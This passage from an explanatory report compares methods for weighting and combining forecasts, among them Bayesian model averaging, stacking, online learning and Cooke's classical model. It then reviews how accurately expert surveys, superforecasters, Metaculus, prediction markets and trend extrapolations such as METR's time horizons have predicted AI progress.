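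The differences in accuracy behind the puzzle are also small. Smith and Wallis reanalysed an example from Stock and Watson's earlier work and judged that the simple average's advantage had no practical significance. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same forecasts need surprisingly different weights before a test can reliably show which is more accurate. Equal weighting is therefore hard to beat in economics, but small departures from it usually do little harm.

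### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Bayesian model averaging treats the candidates as hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each starts with a prior probability, which the statistician updates using Bayes' theorem. With even odds at the start, this calculation gave the invented trend extrapolation and survey their weights of 0.74 and 0.26.

No minimum record is needed, because the weights start at the prior and move as outcomes arrive. They move fast, though, and if the trend extrapolation kept the same average advantage over ten questions, the odds in its favour would reach about 31 to 1. The calculation treats every outcome as independent evidence, so if a single powerful AI model settled all ten questions at once, those odds would be far too high.

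An older Bayesian rule changes the weights more slowly. According to *Forecast combinations*, Bunn proposed in 1975 to weight each method by the probability that it will be the most accurate on any given occasion, starting from a subjective estimate. For example, an analyst could begin as if each of two methods had already won five times. The trend extrapolation was closer on all three invented questions, so its weight would rise from 5/10 to 8/13, or 0.62. The review reports that this approach performs well when there is little past data. It does so through shrinkage, because the ten imaginary contests keep the weights nearly equal until the real record grows.

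A more serious problem arises when none of the candidates is true. No one believes that an expert survey or a compute-based model correctly describes how AI develops. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging flawed in this situation. As data accumulate, it normally puts almost all the weight on the candidate with the best overall score, even if a mixture would forecast better.

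Bayesian model averaging can give one method nearly all the weight even when an equal average of the methods would score better. In an invented record of 100 questions, half concern benchmark scores and half concern how widely businesses adopt AI. Method A always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.80 on benchmark questions and 0.30 on adoption questions. Method B always gives it 0.30 on benchmark questions and 0.75 on adoption questions. Method A is slightly better overall, so Bayesian model averaging gives it a weight of 0.96 after 100 questions and more than 0.99 after 200. Yet an equal average of the two methods has an average log score of −0.62, better than −0.71 for A and −0.75 for B.

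Stacking avoids this by searching for the weights whose combined forecast scores best. In the invented record, it gives A a weight of 0.53. According to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), Wolpert introduced the method in 1992, and it relies on cross-validation. The statistician leaves out an observation, fits each model to the rest and scores its prediction of the missing one, so that a flexible model can't gain weight by memorising the data. Forecasts published before the outcome don't need this step. Yao and colleagues extended stacking to full probability distributions and to any scoring rule that rewards honesty, and recommended it over Bayesian model averaging.

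Stacking also estimates its weights from the record, so it has the same problem as Bates and Granger's formula when the record is short. Weigel searched for the best-scoring weights for two seasonal forecasting systems, which was effectively stacking, and the resulting weights did worse than an equal average when there were less than 20 years of outcomes. To make their method more stable, Yao and colleagues add regularisation, a penalty that keeps estimates from reacting too strongly to the data.

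### Online learning: a guarantee about the total

Computer scientists who study online learning look for guarantees that hold without any assumptions about how outcomes arise. They start with equal weights on N methods, forecast each question with the linear pool, and update the weights by Bayes' theorem after each outcome. The pool's total log score is never more than ln N below that of the single method that turns out to be best.

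To prove this, let P_i be the product of the probabilities that method i gave to the outcomes so far. Because the pool updates by Bayes' theorem, the same product for the pool is the average of the P_i. The average of N nonnegative numbers is at least the largest divided by N. Taking logarithms turns the division by N into a subtraction of ln N.

For the trend extrapolation and the survey, the pool gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.700, 0.657 and 0.743. Their product is 0.342, the average of the two methods' own products, 0.504 and 0.18. The pool's total log score is −1.07, which is 0.39 below the trend extrapolation's −0.69 and within the limit of ln 2, or 0.69. For four methods the limit is 1.39, however many questions there are. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains that such a fixed limit exists only for certain scoring rules, including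 the log score.

The guarantee covers a total over past questions but not the result on the next one. For example, one method may have done so well that it holds 97 percent of the weight, while three others hold 1 percent each. If the leader then gives the actual outcome of the next question a 2 percent chance and the others each give it 90 percent, the pool gives it less than 5 percent. An equal average would have given it 68 percent. The total still satisfies the limit, but that doesn't help someone whose most important decision depended on this question.

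The guarantee is also weak for short records. A shortfall of 1.39 spread over ten questions is 0.14 per question, which can exceed the difference between two good methods. Over a thousand questions, the shortfall per question is negligible. If every method forecasts badly, a pool that nearly matches the best one will also forecast badly.

The pool also may not come close to the best fixed mixture of methods, which can be much better than any single method. Other algorithms are designed to match that mixture, but the limits on their total shortfall do grow with the number of questions. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the best limits for linear pools grow only with the logarithm of that number. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) gives a limit for a different algorithm that grows roughly with the square root. With four methods and 100 questions, that limit allows a shortfall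 of 0.48 per question, which is most of the gap between a perfect forecaster and one who always answers 50 percent. Other variants allow the best method to change over time.

### Cooke's model: could ten questions be enough?

Risk analysts have the strongest case that a short record can suffice. They often need numbers that no data can supply, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, so they ask a panel of experts. Roger Cooke's classical model weights the experts by their answers to seed questions. These are factual questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that analysts have used the model to support decisions throughout the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and also in public health and aviation safety.

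For each seed question, an expert usually states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The calibration score measures how well the expert meets this standard. With N seed questions, and s_k the share of true values that fell in bin k and p_k the share that should have, the analyst computes

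T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k/p_k)

and compares T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance.

The score falls steeply as experts become overconfident. The table shows the score for ten seed questions, assuming the misses split evenly between too high and too low and the other answers split evenly around the median.

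| True values outside the expert's 90 percent range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

The information score is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a narrow part of the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so an expert can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the true value.

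Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the model on 33 professional studies. Each had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 seed questions, most often ten. They computed weights from about 80 percent of the seed questions, scored the pooled forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible division. Performance-based weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, and on average its combined score was 44 percent higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least 26 wins about once in a thousand times.

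So few questions could work partly because the experts differed so much. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke later reported, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Ten questions are enough to identify someone whose 90 percent ranges miss half the time, but not to separate economists whose errors are nearly the same size, whatever the weighting rule. The model also worked better in studies where at least one expert was well calibrated. In one study, about San Diego, it did worse than equal weighting however the questions were divided.

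In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised the main objection, which was that early evidence for the model came from scoring the weights on the same questions that had set them. He instead left out one question at a time, recomputed the weights and scored the pooled forecast on the missing question. Performance-based weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in five.

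Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance-based weighting. For example, if two experts give a coin an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of landing heads, and it lands heads exactly half the time, Bayes' theorem should weight them equally and the pooled chance of heads should be 50 percent. But leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as likely to be right, so the pool gives tails only a 32 percent chance and scores badly on the omitted toss. Leaving out one head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32 percent. This is a flaw in Clemen's test, and Colson and Cooke reduced it by holding out a fifth of the questions. With ten seed questions, however, that leaves only two to score the forecast on.

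Their result also depends on how they measure success. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparisons of this kind judge the pooled forecast by the same product of calibration and information that determines the weights. On held-out questions in the 33 studies, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equal ones but scored higher because they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence might therefore prefer the equal average. Colson and Cooke cite one comparison that doesn't rely on that score, an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues. In it, the weighted forecast's median was closer to the truth in 74 percent of 75 million held-out predictions, though these all came from repeatedly dividing the same 62 studies.

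Clemen thought Cooke's model probably needed more than ten seed questions. A recent experiment with language models in place of human experts supports this view. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the combination got 85.9 percent right, while a competing scheme called global weighting got 86.5 percent. With fifty, Cooke's weights got 87.4 percent right and global weighting got 86.8 percent.

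### What makes seed questions a fair test

Seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the questions the analyst wants answered. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students in both calibration and information on technical questions. This is some evidence that seed questions from the right field measure expertise as well as general skill at stating probabilities.

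Seed questions should also be independent of one another, which is hard to achieve when they must be relevant to the target. Analysts often take them from the same set of measurements as the target, so they may cover one indicator in several regions or years. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that a single surprise can then push many true values into the same outer bin, making an expert who was wrong about only one thing look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5 percent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent.

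Calleo analyzed the seed questions in three studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, and estimated that the studies' 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, adding more of them can never provide more information than about 15 independent questions would.

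Finally, success on the seed questions has to predict success on the target questions. This condition is the hardest to check because the true answers to the target questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke could therefore test only whether performance on some seed questions predicted performance on others. Analysts can defend extending that result to the target questions when the two kinds of question are similar, as with questions about last year's and next year's gas emissions from the same volcano. AI benchmark questions are much less similar to questions about the arrival of AGI.

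## How accurate have expert surveys, superforecasters and prediction markets been about AI?

Forecasters who rely on judgement have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They have both overestimated and underestimated its effects outside the laboratory. These statements are based on published records of fewer than 300 resolved questions about AI, more than half of them from Metaculus.

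### Early predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single date, and these dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

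Fifteen of the predicted dates for human-level AI had already passed, and all 15 were too early. Until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can only be proved too early, so these 15 failures can't show whether the people who gave later dates were any more accurate.

Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, which both men acknowledge. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, so they counted some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong later regrouped the data, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of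 those by other AI researchers. These data can't show which group was more accurate.

### What AI researchers expected of narrower milestones

Forecasts of narrower milestones can be checked sooner. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no consistent bias, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 percent range.

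Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new, and got a very different result. By Alexander's grading, nine milestones came earlier than the median predicted date and none came later. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey closed, when the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

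The count of nine to none exaggerates the contrast between the two surveys. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so any milestone reached in 2023 had to count as early. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the researchers' 90 percent ranges, which is better evidence of poor forecasting.

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard or an easy task, regardless of when Grace asked them. If they had all done this, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between that and no change. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were accurate partly by luck. A weighting rule applied in early 2022 would have given expert surveys more weight just before they did badly.

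The milestones in mathematics have since produced much larger errors. The median survey date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, conceded a bet in 2026 against AI writing a paper of that standard. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an OpenAI system went well beyond that standard in September 2026 by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The 2016 survey was therefore about 40 years too late and the 2022 survey about 11.

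Nine of the milestones that Alexander marked as unachieved had a median forecast of 2026 in 2016, so they are now also due. They include assembling any Lego set and composing a song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift, though grading the song would take some judgement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of which would resolve within a few years and others not until 2100. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about long-term risks.

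Participants worked through four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four of the AI outcomes.

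| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

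Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. The product of the probabilities given to those outcomes is about 65 times larger for the experts. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem would give the experts 98 percent of the weight, but four closely related outcomes are far too little evidence for that much confidence. Even with all the weight on the experts, the pooled forecast would have given these outcomes an average probability of only 25 percent.

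Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant and was small compared with the differences between individuals. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as extending the current trend.

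Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but which group was more accurate depended on the subject. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on both these questions and the AI ones, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. Someone combining AI forecasts needs to know about this difference, but a single weight for each group, computed from all 38 questions, would average it away.

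Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and they were not a representative sample of the field. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI published a comparison of the forecasts with what happened.

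| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
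| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results much better than the tournament's participants had. But their task was easier, because they forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's forecasts were made about three years before its results.

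The final median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards. A weighting rule that used only the final median would overstate the group's accuracy at both times.

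The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey itself, because its starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58 percent of their 80 percent ranges included the true figure, compared with 70 to 87 percent on the benchmarks.

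The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 percent for the same rise in the rating for model autonomy, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three happened. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. On the last of the three, many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

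People who expected AGI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These results give no reason to favour either group's date for AGI.

### Metaculus and the prediction markets

Metaculus has the largest record on AI, and it includes a direct test of performance-based weighting. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI and 88 that asked for a number or a date, comparing two ways of combining its users' forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median calculated without regard to users' records. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users who did well before, then moves the result towards 0 or 1 to correct for excessive caution.

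For questions about quantities, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. This score treats one forecast as many yes/no forecasts of the form "will the answer be at most x?" and averages their Brier scores over all values of x, so lower is again better.

| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Quantities and dates (ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
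| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted version, the Metaculus Prediction, did better on yes/no questions and slightly worse on quantities. Neither difference can be attributed to weighting alone, because the Metaculus Prediction also changes how confident the forecast is. A reviewer later noted that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst of the quantity questions, and that making its forecast more confident made the problem worse.

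Some critics had called the record on yes/no questions little better than chance, based on a smaller set where the Community Prediction scored 0.237. Metaculus replied that many AI questions are close calls, on which even an ideal forecaster scores badly. In its simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Metaculus users seem to find AI harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo that compared Metaculus with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. Metaculus beat the formula by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. Either AI is less predictable or Metaculus picks harder questions about it.

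A more recent Metaculus forecast missed by far more than these averages would suggest. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Metaculus's forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users rarely update old forecasts, so active users probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, though not nearly as soon as 2026. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the same conjecture as an example of a problem whose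 solution date nobody knows how to predict.

Prediction markets have a large track record, but little of it concerns AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts mostly matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. The results support crowd forecasting in general, but accuracy on next week's news is weak evidence of how well a market will forecast an unfamiliar breakthrough.

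Traders had put a 5 percent chance on somebody settling P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, before 2028. In the week after the Riemann proof, the price rose above 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. The question is still open, so neither price can be scored yet.

### The expert panel's first results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, began in 2025, and few of its questions have resolved. One of its questions is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, collected in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially assisting in a solution, by 2027,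 a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040.

A year later OpenAI's system solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof settles the question, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. These shouldn't count as three separate results, because one event decided all of them. Superforecasters and the public had given probabilities similar to the experts', so the outcome also doesn't show which group forecasts better.

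Many of the more doubtful panellists gave low probabilities because they took the question to require the prize itself to be awarded, and the rules require at least two years between publication and an award. On that reading they could still be right about 2027. Others doubted that current AI could do such work. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do it within about 18 months. That prediction was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company. The result surprised people at OpenAI too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying of the six problems the company gave its system, "We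 didn't expect it to solve any."

Forecasts on two other questions already look low, although neither question has been resolved. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the 14 percent forecast amounted to about two, so the five-year error in the forecast comes from a difference of three problems.

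The other question was about METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon, at 80 percent success, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

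### Hits and misses without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest run of yearly predictions. Since 2018, each edition has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for those partly right.

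Comparing 48 percent with a coin toss doesn't tell us whether the authors forecast well, because they didn't state probabilities. The same published verdicts are consistent with very different Brier scores. Suppose the partly right predictions count as misses. If the authors had privately given every prediction a 90 percent chance, their score would be 0.43, which is terrible. If they had given 80 percent to each eventual hit and 30 percent to the rest, it would be 0.07, better than any score in this section.

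The authors' accuracy also depends on which predictions they choose to make. They pick events that would be notable if they happened, such as a particular acquisition or a benchmark being surpassed. They point out that someone who always predicted nothing unusual would score well but tell readers nothing. This may be why they mostly erred by expecting events too soon, the opposite of the surveys' error. In 2023, for example, they predicted that a group would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which proved premature.

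They also grade their own predictions, and they judged five of the ten from 2025 partly right. Counting every partly right prediction as a hit would raise the overall hit rate from 48 to 67 percent. The detailed verdicts still help identify weak spots. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partly right ones, they scored 75 percent on what AI companies would do and 38 percent on both investment and geopolitics.

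### How many AI questions have resolved

These sources' scores don't show which is most accurate, because the sources mostly answered different questions over different periods. A Brier score of 0.207 on Metaculus might reflect more skill than a lower (better) score on easier questions. Experts and superforecasters did answer the same questions in the tournament and the panel, but those two records are among the shortest on AI.

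| Source | Forecasters | Resolved AI questions | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala | Various authors, 1950s to 2012 | 15 | All missed; no probabilities | Too early, the only error possible |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 researchers | At least 13 | Six dates too early and six too late by 2023 | Mixed, then 40 years too late on theorems |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | About 740 researchers | 10 | Eight of the first nine outside the 90% range | Too late |
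| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 4 with probabilities above, among 38 on all subjects | Average probability of the outcome: experts 25%, superforecasters 10% | Progress too slow |
| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers, forecasting 2025 | 10 | Close on most benchmarks; Brier score 0.26 on three risk ratings | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
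| Metaculus | Users of the site, up to 2023 | 152 | Brier score 0.207 on 64; ranked probability score 0.096 on 88 | Not reported overall; later far too late on Riemann |
| LEAP | 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, 2025 | 1, with three dates | Brier score 0.81 for 2027, if the proof counts | Too late |
| State of AI Report | Its authors, 2018 to 2025 | 69 | 33 hits, 13 partial, 23 misses; no probabilities | Mostly too early |

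## How accurate have trend extrapolation and compute-based models been about AI?

Human forecasters have found it hard to beat simple extrapolation of recent trends, but AI has often progressed faster than those extrapolations predicted. The best-known compute-based model was about right on hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. AI 2027, a widely read scenario, predicted faster progress than occurred, though its authors' estimate of the gap depends on which predictions they count and how they average them.

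### Two simple rules in the 2022 tournament

Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay at its latest value and the other that its recent trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak signs that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change rule, but the median didn't beat the trend rule.

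The institute says the rules succeeded because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. Because the comparison pools AI with nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, it doesn't establish that extending the trend worked for AI.

The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks. Scores on all three rose further than most participants thought likely, so a forecast of no rise would have missed by more than theirs did. The trend rule may have done better, but a new benchmark has few past scores to extrapolate from, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a single event with no trend to extend.

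Some separate evidence suggests that ignoring trends hurts AI forecasts. To explain why the AI Digest survey underestimated progress on Cybench, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at the few dozen respondents who had given reasons for their answers. Some had argued that the benchmark was hard but had not extrapolated its existing trend. Many had also overestimated companies' reluctance to report better scores. This explanation is an informed guess from a small sample, but it fits the tournament result.

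### What the time-horizon trend predicted

METR's time horizons provide a clearer test, because the series concerns AI alone and people made public forecasts from it. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person time t, the original method assumes

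log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the system's ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50 percent, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80 percent the left side is 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With a β of 0.6, that factor is about 5, so a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have one of about 2.4 hours at 80 percent.

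*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) reported that the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people about that long. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the faster rate.

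The table extends both rates from 50 minutes in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and compares them with METR's later estimates.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

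The long-run trend was too slow both times. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of METR's 95 percent interval was about twice the extrapolated figure. The faster trend came close in November and fell inside the interval in February. METR revised its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. The two columns differ even though both extrapolate trends from the same data. In March 2025 nobody could tell whether six points reflected a new trend or chance, so a forecaster had to use judgement to choose between the two trends.

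Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly such a choice can go out of date. In January, her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if that could be measured. Going from 12 hours to 100 would take about three doublings in ten months.

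The same thing happened in cybersecurity, where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its own time-horizon series. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster curve. AISI had cautioned that the curve was meant to describe past results, not to predict future ones.

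Meanwhile, METR's measurements were reaching their limit. METR had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The longest tasks took about 30 hours, too short to test a forecast of 100 hours. METR stopped adding models to the original plot after Claude Mythos in May 2026.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued on some tasks, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new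 tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The trend has therefore been accurate or underestimated progress on the kind of task it was based on, but a forecaster who had extended it to research design would have a worse record.

### How well can anyone measure a time horizon?

A forecast can be scored only as accurately as its outcome is measured, and a time horizon is a statistical estimate. METR usually had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of tasks it had no usable timings, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

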